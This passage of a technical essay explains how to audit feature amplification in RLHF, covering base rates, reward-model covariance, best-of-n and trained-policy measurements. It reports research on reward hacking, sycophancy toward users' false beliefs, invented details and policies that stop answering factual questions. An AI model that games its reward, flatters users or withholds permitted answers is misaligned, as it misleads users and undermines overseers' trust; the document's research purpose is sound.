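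Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. Many of the refused requests were harmful, so a developer would not want a model to learn all of this preference against refusals. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. How much raters value a feature therefore depends on who they are and what they asked.

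The features capture a good part of what raters respond to. In predicting choices, they achieved on average about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. For 5,000 comparisons in which annotators had explained their choice, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

The method has gaps that matter for an audit, though. It can only find features on which the paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair flatter the user, the data cannot reveal a preference about flattery, yet a policy might still produce more of it after training. The method also leaves out the prompts, which did not change how well it predicted choices but could hide features that depend on the prompt, such as agreement with a user's mistaken claim. The researchers removed mathematics and coding questions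 because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Since the features describe differences within pairs, an auditor still has to label individual answers to find what share has a given feature.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for features inside the reward model. It records which texts activate each component, has GPT-4o describe what those texts have in common, and sorts the features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. One positive feature responds to structured analysis in mathematics and programming, another to ethical considerations such as privacy. This approach could reveal features on which the pairs in a preference dataset seldom differ. But a positive correlation doesn't show whether the model rewards a feature too much, because useful and overvalued features can both correlate with human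 preferences.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed list of features for comparisons over time and adding features found in the data. The auditor then needs to measure the added features on fresh data. Among 32 candidates, a few will look amplified by chance, and measuring them on the same answers used to find them would repeat the error.

### What "already highly rated" can mean

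The interaction counts that recommender research uses for popularity take no account of how many people saw each item. In text the equivalent would be the number of thumbs-up that answers with a feature have received, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot ends most of its answers with a question to the user:

| | Ends with a question | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 10,000 | 2,000 |
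| Thumbs-up | 600 | 160 |
| Thumbs-down | 300 | 120 |
| Thumbs-up per answer shown | 6% | 8% |
| Thumbs-up per rating given | 67% | 57% |

The closing question received far more positive ratings, mainly because the chatbot used it five times as often. Dividing by the number of times each answer was shown reverses the order. But that rate treats the 9,100 people who gave no rating as if they disliked the answer. Some may have been satisfied and closed the window, or typed a reply to the question. Dividing by the number of ratings leaves these people out and puts the closing question ahead again. Which rate is closer to the truth depends on why people gave no rating, and the totals don't show that. Counts are still worth recording if a platform trains on them, because they then drive its feedback loop.

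Comparisons avoid some of this trouble because the judge sees both answers and has to choose, so the feature that appears more often gains no automatic advantage. But an answer's win rate still depends on which answers it is compared with. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example with three items whose values to the user are 3, 2 and 1. Under the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, people choose the best item 88.1% of the time when its only rival is the worst. When the middle item is also available, they choose the best one only 66.5% of the time, even though its value is the same.

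The right correction depends on how people choose. Another formula, the exponomial model, also predicts 88.1% for the pair, but it predicts 70.2% for the best of the three and 5.3% for the worst, compared with 9.0% for the worst under the logit model. In Krause and Oosterhuis's experiments on synthetic data, existing methods recovered people's preferences accurately only when they assumed the right model. An auditor should therefore not mix win rates from datasets that show two answers with those from datasets that show four, such as Community Alignment. Random choice would give a win rate of 50% with two answers and 25% with four.

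For pairs of answers, the clearest measure is how often the answer with the feature wins when the other lacks it, with length held constant if possible. A losing answer may still be good, because the judge only rated the other one better.

### Four possible base rates

Any base rate has to come from the same prompts as the policy's outputs. Lists are more common in replies to recipe requests than in replies to messages about a bereavement, so a change in the mix of prompts could look like amplification.

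The feature's share in the reference policy's outputs is usually the easiest base rate to obtain, at least for the developer. The auditor gives both models the same prompts under the same sampling settings and labels the answers. The ratio of their shares then reflects everything that training changed, for better or worse. This ratio is unreliable for rare features, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives a ratio of 10 that may depend on a handful of answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out a similar weakness in DPO's implicit reward, which divides by the reference policy's probability and becomes poorly calibrated when that probability is small.

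A feature's share of the responses raters saw describes the choices available to them. It equals the reference policy's share only if the candidates came from that policy under the same settings, and often they did not. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, drew its candidates from 21 different models. Community Alignment drew its candidates from one model, which was told to write four answers with diverse values. If raters rarely saw a list, an auditor can infer little about whether they like lists from a low share of lists among their choices.

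The base rate can be the share of rater-preferred responses that contain the feature, which reflects the raters' judgement. A policy exceeds this rate when it uses the feature more often than those responses did. The rate also reflects the raters' errors, so comparing a policy with it cannot reveal a bias that the policy copied from them without amplifying it.

The audit is meant to measure how much more often a feature appears than quality alone would explain, so the most suitable base rate is the feature's share among the answers a trusted quality measure would select. Experts could judge the same candidates with more time and with sources to check, or a program could test the answers. These judgements are expensive and cover fewer prompts. A gold reward model costs less but may reproduce the raters' preferences.

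### One policy, three ratios

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers from the reference policy, and 20% of those answers contain lists. Lists appear in 24% of the answers the raters preferred, 30% of the answers the reward model scored higher in the same pairs, and 60% of the trained policy's outputs on the same prompts.

| Base rate | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, 20% | 60/20 = 3 | How much more common did lists become over the whole process? |
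| Human-preferred answers, 24% | 60/24 = 2.5 | How far does the policy exceed the answers people chose? |
| Reward-model-preferred answers, 30% | 60/30 = 2 | How much did optimisation add to the reward model's own choices? |

The 30% figure is a base rate only for an audit of the optimisation step, because in any wider audit the reward model is part of the system being audited. Human choice raised the share of lists by a factor of 1.2, the reward model by a further 1.25, and optimisation by a further 2, for an overall factor of 3. If experts who judged the same pairs chose answers with lists 22% of the time, the ratio against the quality measure would be 60/22, or about 2.7.

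These shares don't directly show how strong the preferences are. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws, both contain a list in 4% of pairs and exactly one does in 32%. For lists to make up 24% of the winners, people must choose the answer with a list in 62.5% of the mixed pairs (0.04 + 0.32 × 0.625 = 0.24). The same calculation gives 81% for the reward model. If a judge always chose the list, lists would still make up only 36% of the winners, so choosing between two candidates could not produce the policy's 60%. Optimisation selects much more strongly than a single comparison, which explains some of the ratio of 2.5. A fairer quality base rate would come from using the trusted measure to pick from more candidates per prompt.

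### Whether shares ought to match preferences

Recommender research treats a ratio of 1 as an ideal called calibration, and *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gave it its standard form. If a Netflix user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list of recommendations would be about 70% romances and 30% action films.

A recommender trained for accuracy can miss this target even when its estimate of the user's tastes is correct. Given only the user's genre proportions, it is right 70% of the time if it always predicts romance, but only 58% of the time if it predicts each genre in proportion (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Adding information about individual films may not help. In the MovieLens data, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. The user favours romance by more than that (70/30, or 2.3 to 1), so even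 the tenth romance is more likely to be watched than the top action film, and all ten recommendations are romances.

Steck corrected the lists by re-ranking them, with a setting that balanced predicted interest against calibration. An intermediate setting removed about 60% of the mismatch in lists of ten. Recall, the share of films the user later watched that appeared in the list, fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. Near-complete calibration cut recall to 0.090.

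Recall on old data may overstate how much real users lose. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found only one field test among the 53 papers they surveyed. In that test, calibrating for popularity promoted less popular items without reducing clicks. Only four papers reported user studies. In the largest, with 500 participants, people noticed improvements in fairness only when the system pointed them out. The survey also describes cases where the target is doubtful. A user's past interests may be out of date, and a news service that matched them could suppress an important story because it was popular.

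Xiao and colleagues apply a similar ideal to language models. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a policy that simply maximises reward will always give the first. They propose *preference matching*, in which the policy would give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. Standard RLHF does not do this. Writing β for the weight of the KL penalty, its best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

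The trained policy matches people's preferences when β is 1 and the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and the reference policy chooses apples 80% of the time. With β at 1, the trained policy will choose apples 90% of the time (0.56/0.62), even though the reward model is perfectly accurate.

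In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority answer disappears. They use the term for cases where the reference policy gives one answer almost no probability and the KL penalty keeps it out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses it for collapse that occurs when developers remove the penalty. The mathematics supports both accounts, and an auditor should establish which applies, because a stronger penalty would make the first case worse but help in the second.

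If the reward model is accurate, so that a list wins 62.5% of mixed pairs, and only lists affect the reward, then by the same formula the trained policy's share of lists would rise from 20% to 29% with β at 1, 41% at 0.5 and 66% at 0.25. A weak penalty could therefore let a mild preference for lists raise their share to 60% without any error in the reward model. The ratio of 2.5 shows that lists have spread well beyond their share of preferred answers, but not that the reward model overvalues them.

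The experiments with preference matching are less persuasive than the theory. On Llama-2-7B, the method reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average length of answers rose from 108 to 254. The first version of the method made a smaller model produce unreadable text, and the researchers had to limit matching to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference policy. They also found that, when they compared the probabilities of exact answers, the reference policy gave nearly all the probability to one answer in most pairs, which they suspect was largely due to differences in length. This is weak evidence that the model had left out a minority opinion, because the less probable answer may have expressed the same opinion at greater length. Grouping answers by meaning before comparing them would be a better test.

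A more basic objection to matching is that an assistant should give the best answer it can. If 30% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a matched policy would be wrong 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer.

Even on matters of taste, matching can serve individuals badly. A list of ten films can satisfy two interests, but a user normally receives one answer. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists. If the other 82% prefer lists, always using lists suits 82% of people, while using them for a random 82% of answers suits about 70%. Learning each person's preference would be better than either. When the researchers tried this for formatting, using up to 16 conversations per person, their predictions of people's choices improved by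 a small but statistically significant amount.

Matching makes more sense when the user needs to know how opinion is distributed. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Matching can also be justified on contested questions, because millions of people may consult the same model and a minority view could vanish from its answers. Sampling opinions in proportion is one remedy, and presenting several views in a single answer is another. PRISM's annotators seem to have wanted something like the second, since they favoured neutral language on contested topics and marked answers down both for asserting a definite opinion and for declining to express one.

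The base rate should therefore vary with the prompt. For questions with a checkable answer, the auditor should use the share that a trusted quality measure selects and ignore how raters divided. For formatting and tone, the human-preferred share is a reasonable starting point, although exceeding it warrants investigation but does not prove a fault. When users want to know what people think, the auditor can compare the policy's answers directly with the distribution of opinion, provided the raters resemble the population in question.

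## Measuring amplification in the reward model and in the trained policy

An auditor who has defined a feature and chosen a base rate can measure amplification in three stages, each requiring more resources than the last. First, the auditor samples answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and compares the average scores of answers with and without the feature. Second, the auditor uses best-of-n selection to see which of many answers the reward model scores highest. Third, the auditor counts how often the feature appears in the trained policy's outputs at several KL distances. At every stage, the base rate is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompts that have the feature.

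| Stage | What it requires | What it can reveal that cheaper stages cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A few scored answers per prompt | The likely direction of change |
| Best-of-n | Dozens or hundreds of scored answers per prompt | The effect of the very highest scores, which an average can hide |
| Trained policy | A training run, or checkpoints saved from one | Outputs the reference policy hardly ever writes, and habits that spread between prompts |

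Measuring amplification in the reward model takes far less computation than measuring it in the trained policy. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,950 hours of processor time for training runs on a small model, and less than 100 hours for all sampling, scoring and reward-model training.

### From scores to shares

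Under standard RLHF, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. We can therefore use scores on the reference policy's answers to predict a change in the trained policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia do this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to calculate how the frequency of any behaviour changes. They apply the result to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but the same mathematics applies to other behaviours, such as using bulleted lists.

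Call $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ the answer's weight. Let *g* equal 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not, so that the average of *g* is the feature's share. For a single prompt, the share under the optimised policy is

$$E_{\text{opt}}[g] = \frac{E_{\text{ref}}[g\, e^{r/\beta}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$$

where $E_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the reference policy's answers and *Z* is their average weight. Subtracting the original share gives

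$$E_{\text{opt}}[g] - E_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,\, e^{r/\beta})}{Z}$$

The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers with the feature have more weight than the average answer. The right-hand side depends only on the reference policy and the reward model, so an auditor can in principle calculate the change before training starts.

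For a yes-or-no feature the formula becomes simpler. Let *p* be the base share, *m*₁ the average weight of answers with the feature, and *m*₀ the average weight of answers without it. Then

$$\text{new share} = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0} \qquad\qquad \text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose the base share is 10%, and the average weight is 1.5 for that group and 1.0 for the rest. The overall average weight is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.05, so the new share is 0.15/1.05, or 14.3%. The amplification ratio is 1.43.

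The same calculation is easier to see in odds. Before optimisation, one answer has the feature for every nine that do not. Optimisation multiplies those odds by *m*₁/*m*₀, giving 1.5 to 9. Unlike this multiplier, the amplification ratio depends on the base share. With a base share of 50%, the same weights give a new share of 60% and a ratio of only 1.2. The odds multiplier is therefore better for comparing the reward model's effects on common and rare features.

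The paper's β rises with optimisation pressure because it is the inverse of the β used here.

### Scoring the reference policy's answers

When the KL penalty is strong, each weight is close to 1 + *r*/β, and the change in share is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\bigl(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\bigr)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of answers with and without the feature. Under light optimisation, the sign of this gap is enough to show whether the feature will become more or less common.

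The approximation becomes less accurate as the penalty weakens. If all answers within each group had the same score, weights of 1.5 and 1.0 with β at 1 would correspond to a reward gap of about 0.41. The approximation then predicts a rise of 3.6 percentage points, close to the exact 4.3. With the same gap and β at 0.1, it predicts a share of 46%, but the exact share is 87%.

An auditor has to make the comparison separately for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose 80% of replies to a recipe request and 10% of replies to a message about a bereavement contain lists. The reward model gives every recipe reply a 3 and every bereavement reply a 1, whether or not it contains a list. Pooling equal numbers of replies to the two prompts still gives an average score of 2.8 with a list and 1.4 without one, because lists are more common on the prompt with higher scores. Only differences between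 scores on the same prompt are meaningful, so the auditor can remove this problem by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its replies.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the covariance predicts real training. They made eight variants of a reward model that placed either more or less value than the original on headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources, plus a placebo variant with unchanged values. They started from six policies with 1.7 billion parameters, all already partly trained with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each policy, using 200 prompts, and scored the answers with every variant. They fixed their predictions before starting 54 training runs. Because each run replaced one reward model with another, they calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score.

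Forecasts from the six policies agreed on the direction of 20 feature changes, and after 200 steps all 20 matched the predicted direction. With one coefficient fitted for each feature, the forecasts explained 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length. The researchers' plan excluded two variants under which many answers grew until they hit the length limit, but including them raised the figure only to 83%. When the researchers replaced the reward model with three better-trained ones and kept the coefficients from the earlier runs, the forecasts explained 66% of the variation.

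A more intuitive method, which deletes a feature from an answer without changing any other text and records how far the score falls, did worse. It explained 50% of the variation overall and only 7% of the variation in length. A reward model that gives high scores to answers with headers may also be rewarding their length, which deleting the headers hardly changes. Features can also substitute for one another. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the average score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. An auditor who removed one feature at a time would underestimate the total effect of formatting.

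Deletion is still useful because it comes closer to testing what the reward model responds to. A covariance can predict that lists will become more common without showing whether the lists themselves or something that accompanies them raises the reward score.

The formula was worse at predicting how far a policy would move. Most runs used a β of 0.005, for which the change in a feature at the theoretical optimum would be about 200 times the covariance. After 200 steps, the fitted multiples were between 41 and 49. Longer runs with different penalties levelled off, again below the optimum. Estimating the exponential weights directly would not help. With β at 0.005, an answer that scores 0.1 higher receives about 500 million times the weight, so a calculation from 16 samples would amount to checking whether the top-scoring one had the feature. At realistic penalties, it is safer to use the covariance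 with the plain score and treat the result as a forecast of direction.

If the policy was trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the auditor should divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation before calculating the covariance. GRPO does the same division during training, after it subtracts the average score for the prompt from each answer's score. With this change, the forecast explained 75% of the variation in a further set of GRPO runs.

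### Selecting the best of many answers

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the exponential disappears. For an answer *y*, let *U*(*y*) be the fraction of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If *y* is one of the *n* draws, it wins when the other *n* − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{n-1}$. Since *y* could be any of the *n* draws, best-of-n multiplies its original probability by $nU^{n-1}$. The change in a feature's share is therefore

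$$E_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - E_{\text{ref}}[g] = n\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,\, U^{n-1})$$

Suppose 10% of answers have a certain feature, and those answers always outscore the rest. Best-of-n then selects an answer with the feature unless none of the *n* draws has it, so the feature's share after selection is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% with four draws and 81% with sixteen. If the feature is unrelated to reward, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10% however many answers the auditor draws.

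An auditor can use these two cases to interpret a measured ratio. The multiplier cannot exceed *n*, so a ratio of 3.4 from best-of-4 is near the maximum, while the same ratio from best-of-64 would show a much milder preference. The earlier example, in which choosing between pairs could raise the share of lists to at most 36%, used best-of-2.

Auditors do not need new samples for every value of *n*. If they rank *N* scored answers from lowest to highest, the answer at rank *i* wins a random subset of size *n* with probability

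$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

When there are four answers and *n* is 2, the top answer wins half of all possible pairs, the next a third, the next a sixth, and the lowest none. Adding up these probabilities for the answers with the feature gives the feature's share of winning answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same laboratory, used a single batch of 256 answers per prompt to get results for every *n* up to 256. If a reward model gives only a few distinct grades, many answers will tie, and the auditor should break ties at random.

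### When a few high scores reverse the effect

A feature can become rarer under strong optimisation even if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Exponential weights grow fastest for the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers can eventually outweigh all the others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove this with an example in which every answer with the feature scores 1, while most answers without it score 0 and a few score much higher.

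Suppose one in twenty of the answers without the feature scores 5 and the rest score 0. Their average is 0.25, below the average of 1 for answers with the feature, so we would expect from the scores that the feature will spread. With β at 4, its share does rise, from a base of 10% to 11.3%. But the share is only 10.5% with β at 2, and 3.5% with β at 1.

Amplification also reverses under best-of-n, but at a different point. In the same example, the feature's share rises to 30% with four draws and 40% with sixteen, then falls to 5% with sixty-four. With few draws, the exceptional answers seldom appear, and an answer that scores 1 usually wins. Unlike the exponential formula, best-of-n depends only on which answers score higher, not on how much higher they score. An auditor who stopped at sixteen draws would report strong amplification of a feature that heavier optimisation would almost eliminate.

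If the reward model gives a few flattering answers extremely high scores but scores most of them poorly, flattery will look harmless on average but become more common as *n* increases. The auditor should therefore plot the feature's share against *n* instead of reporting one value, and read the highest-scoring answers.

### Features that cannot move

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the binary formula is zero when the reference policy always or never produces a feature. Reweighting cannot make farewells more common if every answer already ends with one, or if none does. In these cases, a ratio of 1 is not evidence that the feature has no effect on reward.

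This applies to each prompt separately, so an overall share can be misleading. A base share of 10% could mean that every prompt produces the feature one time in ten, or that one prompt in ten always produces it and the others never do. The feature can become more common in the first case but not in the second, where the pooled formula would still predict a change.

Very rare features can still be amplified, because a language model seldom gives an output a probability of exactly zero. A sample of 200 answers will miss a feature with a base share of 0.1% about 82% of the time. Yet strong optimisation can easily multiply that feature's odds by 1,000, which would raise its share to 50%. To measure the feature's effect on reward, the auditor can instruct a model to write answers with and without it, then score both sets with the reward model.

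### Testing the method on sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that draws on collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's previous answer. They sampled 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in half and to correct it in the other half. They scored the responses with three public reward models, DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B, which range from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

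On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected them. The proportion was similar across all three reward models and the question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, so averaging over all prompts could have hidden the problem.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. As *n* increased, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. This reasonably tested the prediction because a different model had written the responses used to measure the gap.

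The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. The same model became more sycophantic after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports this result only for all the prompts together, so it does not show whether the increase occurred on the prompts where the reward gap predicted it.

The constructed responses are also confounded, because an instruction to support the user may produce warmer or more confident writing as well as agreement, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. The two sets of responses are equal in size, so they do not show how often the reference policy agrees with users without such an instruction. An auditor needs ordinary samples to measure that base share.

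The three reward models are old by current standards, but some newer ones have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* measured how often a reward model that had favoured the correct answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B switched 22% of the time and an Allen AI reward model based on Llama, also with 8 billion parameters, switched 50% of the time. On multiple-choice arithmetic problems, the figures were 25% and 76%. So an auditor can't infer a reward model's bias from its size or from results for a similar model.

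### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Strong optimisation makes some mistakes in a reward model far more harmful than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by assuming that the gold rewards of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It also assumes that the proxy reward gives the same spread of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. The average gold reward then equals the chance of beating a random answer from the reference policy. The KL divergence depends only on β, so at a given β any difference in quality comes from ranking errors.

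Applying their formula to two simple errors shows how much an error's location matters. The reward model reverses the ranking of the worse half of the answers in one case and of the better half in the other.

| Ranking by the reward model | Win rate, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 58.2% | 90.0% |
| Worse half reversed | 56.6% | 89.8% |
| Better half reversed | 55.6% | 59.5% |

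With light optimisation, the two errors reduce the win rate by similar amounts. With stronger optimisation, reversing the worse half makes almost no difference, but reversing the better half removes about three-quarters of the gain over the reference policy's 50%. This is because stronger optimisation shifts probability towards the top-scoring answers. The top tenth receives 15% of the probability when β is 1 and 63% when it is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model could misrank most answers and still come close to the best possible win rate, provided it ranked a small top fraction correctly.

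Their experiments are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect. They replaced the usual reward model with checklists of criteria, which GPT-4.1 wrote and a smaller model applied. The initial checklists matched GPT-4.1's judgement on 66% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40% of pairs of stronger ones, counting ties as errors. Revising the checklists to distinguish between very good answers raised these figures to 69% and 49%. On medical prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 22% to 31%. Some of that gain may have come from the improved accuracy on weaker answers. GPT-4.1 was also the final judge, so the results provide little evidence about human preferences.

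An audit should therefore examine the top-scoring answers separately. A feature that appears in 10% of all answers but 40% of the top-scoring tenth deserves attention, even if the average scores with and without it are nearly equal. Experts should also focus on the top-scoring answers, because the trained policy's answers will resemble them most.

A small bias can matter as much as a large error if optimisation is strong enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, and shows that reducing the KL penalty, β, magnifies the effect of both. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.9, the presence of a list has a weight of 0.1, and lists are unrelated to quality. With the same reward model throughout, the share of responses with lists rises from a base of 10% to 11% when β is 1, 23%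 when β is 0.1 and 94% when β is 0.02.

### Measuring the trained policy

Scoring and best-of-n both use answers sampled from the reference policy. Training changes the model's parameters, so the policy can start writing answers that would almost never have appeared in those samples. Best-of-256 reaches a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, while the reinforcement-learning runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reached at least 64. Matching that divergence with best-of-n would take more than 10²⁸ samples per prompt.

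In those runs, the researchers trained two small policies, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, against a reward model from each family. They had matched the two reward models for accuracy. They measured how far the proxy reward rose above the gold reward, then removed particular features from the answers to see how much of this excess each feature accounted for.

When a Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting's contribution to the excess was negative after 100 steps but had risen to 35% after 600. Best-of-n sampling from the same starting policy showed no excess from formatting, so an audit that stopped at best-of-n would have missed the largest contributor the researchers identified among the features they could delete.

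The trained policies also differed in how often they answered factual questions. The Qwen policy initially left 10% of them unanswered. Training against the Qwen reward model did not change this, but training against the Llama reward model raised it to 67%, an amplification ratio of 6.7. Training the Llama policy against the Llama reward model raised its unanswered share from 21% to 98%. Instead of answering, these policies typically explained how to look the answer up.

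Scoring a policy's answers before training can miss a large change that training will cause. One experiment used questions about studies, laws and companies that did not exist. On the untrained Qwen policy's answers, the Llama reward model gave invented details the same average score as honest uncertainty, so an auditor would expect no change. After training against that reward model, the policy invented details in 17% of cases, down from 83%. The reward model's preference appeared only in the trained policy's answers, where it scored invented details about half a standard deviation lower than honest uncertainty.

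Reward models may also be less accurate on such answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper bound on the resulting error, which grows as the policy moves towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. If only one feature's share changes, the bound grows by a factor of 1.4 when that share rises from 20% to 60%, and by a factor of 6 when it rises from 1% to 60%. The actual error may be much smaller, but an increase in a rare feature still calls for more checking than the same increase in a common one.

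Habits can also spread from one prompt to another, because the same parameters produce every answer. The per-prompt formula and best-of-n do not account for this spread. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) analyses it for models trained on automatically checked answers, where a faulty checker accepts a particular wrong answer on some prompts. Roughly, the wrong answer becomes more common through this spread if the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers overall. An answer that passes on half of the prompts would therefore spread when the policy's overall pass rate is 40% and decline when it is 60%. By analogy, an auditor should count a feature on prompts where it is useless as well as on those where raters liked it.

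### Choosing points in training

A single measurement at the end of training shows that a feature's share has changed, but not whether it is still changing. Measurements at several KL distances show whether the share rose early and levelled off, or only began to rise once quality had stopped improving. Wang and colleagues' forecasting experiments show that early measurements can mislead. Between steps 20 and 30, their forecasts ranked six reward-model variants almost perfectly by the gap between proxy and gold reward, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a developer relying on the early results would probably have chosen a poor variant. The forecasts for individual features still held at that point.

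Policies moved furthest under variants that reduced the reward for headers, where headers fell two to three times as much as forecast. The researchers traced part of the gap to the covariance, which changed as the policy moved. In a later experiment, they recalculated it after 400 steps. Where the reward for formatting had been cut, the covariance had doubled with one penalty setting and changed sign with another. The sign did not change with the three better-trained reward models, so a reversal isn't inevitable. Still, an auditor with access to checkpoints should recalculate the covariance at each one, using fresh answers from that checkpoint.

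Developers who correct one feature after an audit need to keep measuring the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the biases most likely to grow when developers penalise length, because reward models rely on several correlated features.

The measurements from best-of-n and reinforcement learning can go on one chart, but equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation. Also plotting the feature's share against the proxy reward would help show whether a difference comes from the method or from the amount of optimisation. Repeated rounds of training on new ratings complicate the comparison further because the reward model also changes.

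### When there is no separate reward model

For a policy trained with DPO, the formula for the implicit reward is

$$r = c + \beta\,(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the answer's probabilities under the trained and reference policies, and *c* is a constant for each prompt. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives back the trained policy, so a prediction made by putting this reward through the scoring stage is correct by construction and provides no independent evidence. The implicit reward is useful for finding which answers gained the most probability. To measure a feature's share, it is simpler to sample from both models and count the answers that have it.

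Before training, the preference data can indicate the likely direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia take every pair in which only one answer has the feature, compute the log-odds that judges prefer that answer, and average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

A win rate above 50% is not enough to predict amplification, because the average log odds can still be negative. Suppose judges choose the answer with the feature 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, and 1% of the time in the rest. The overall win rate is 54%, but the average log odds are −0.09, because the log odds in the remaining tenth are so strongly negative. Light optimisation would then make the feature slightly less common.

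Most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which is too few to estimate the odds for that pair. An auditor can instead train a small reward model on the same comparisons and use it for scoring and best-of-n. Its results would indicate what the data encourages, though a DPO policy trained on the same data might learn something different. This approach also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and the paper constructs a case with inconsistent preferences in which the average log odds are positive but the fitted reward gap is negative.

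An outside auditor can measure the change directly if the developer has published intermediate checkpoints. Wang and colleagues did this for Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the end of DPO, the share of answers with structured formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points. It then stayed flat during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Preference training is therefore the likely source of the increase, although comparing checkpoints cannot separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from that of the preference data.

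## Separating amplification from quality

An amplification ratio above 1 shows that a feature has become more common. Over-optimisation also requires that quality has failed to keep up with the reward, and counting features doesn't measure quality. If lists rise from 20% of answers to 60% and readers find the new answers clearer, the ratio is 3 but the answers have improved. Recommender researchers face the same problem when they ask whether people like a popular item or have just seen it more often than other items.

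### When popularity is evidence of quality

In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) work out when recommending the most popular items is a good strategy. They define popularity as an item's number of positive ratings. People can only rate what they have discovered, so this number depends on how many people find the item, how many of them like it, and how many record an opinion.

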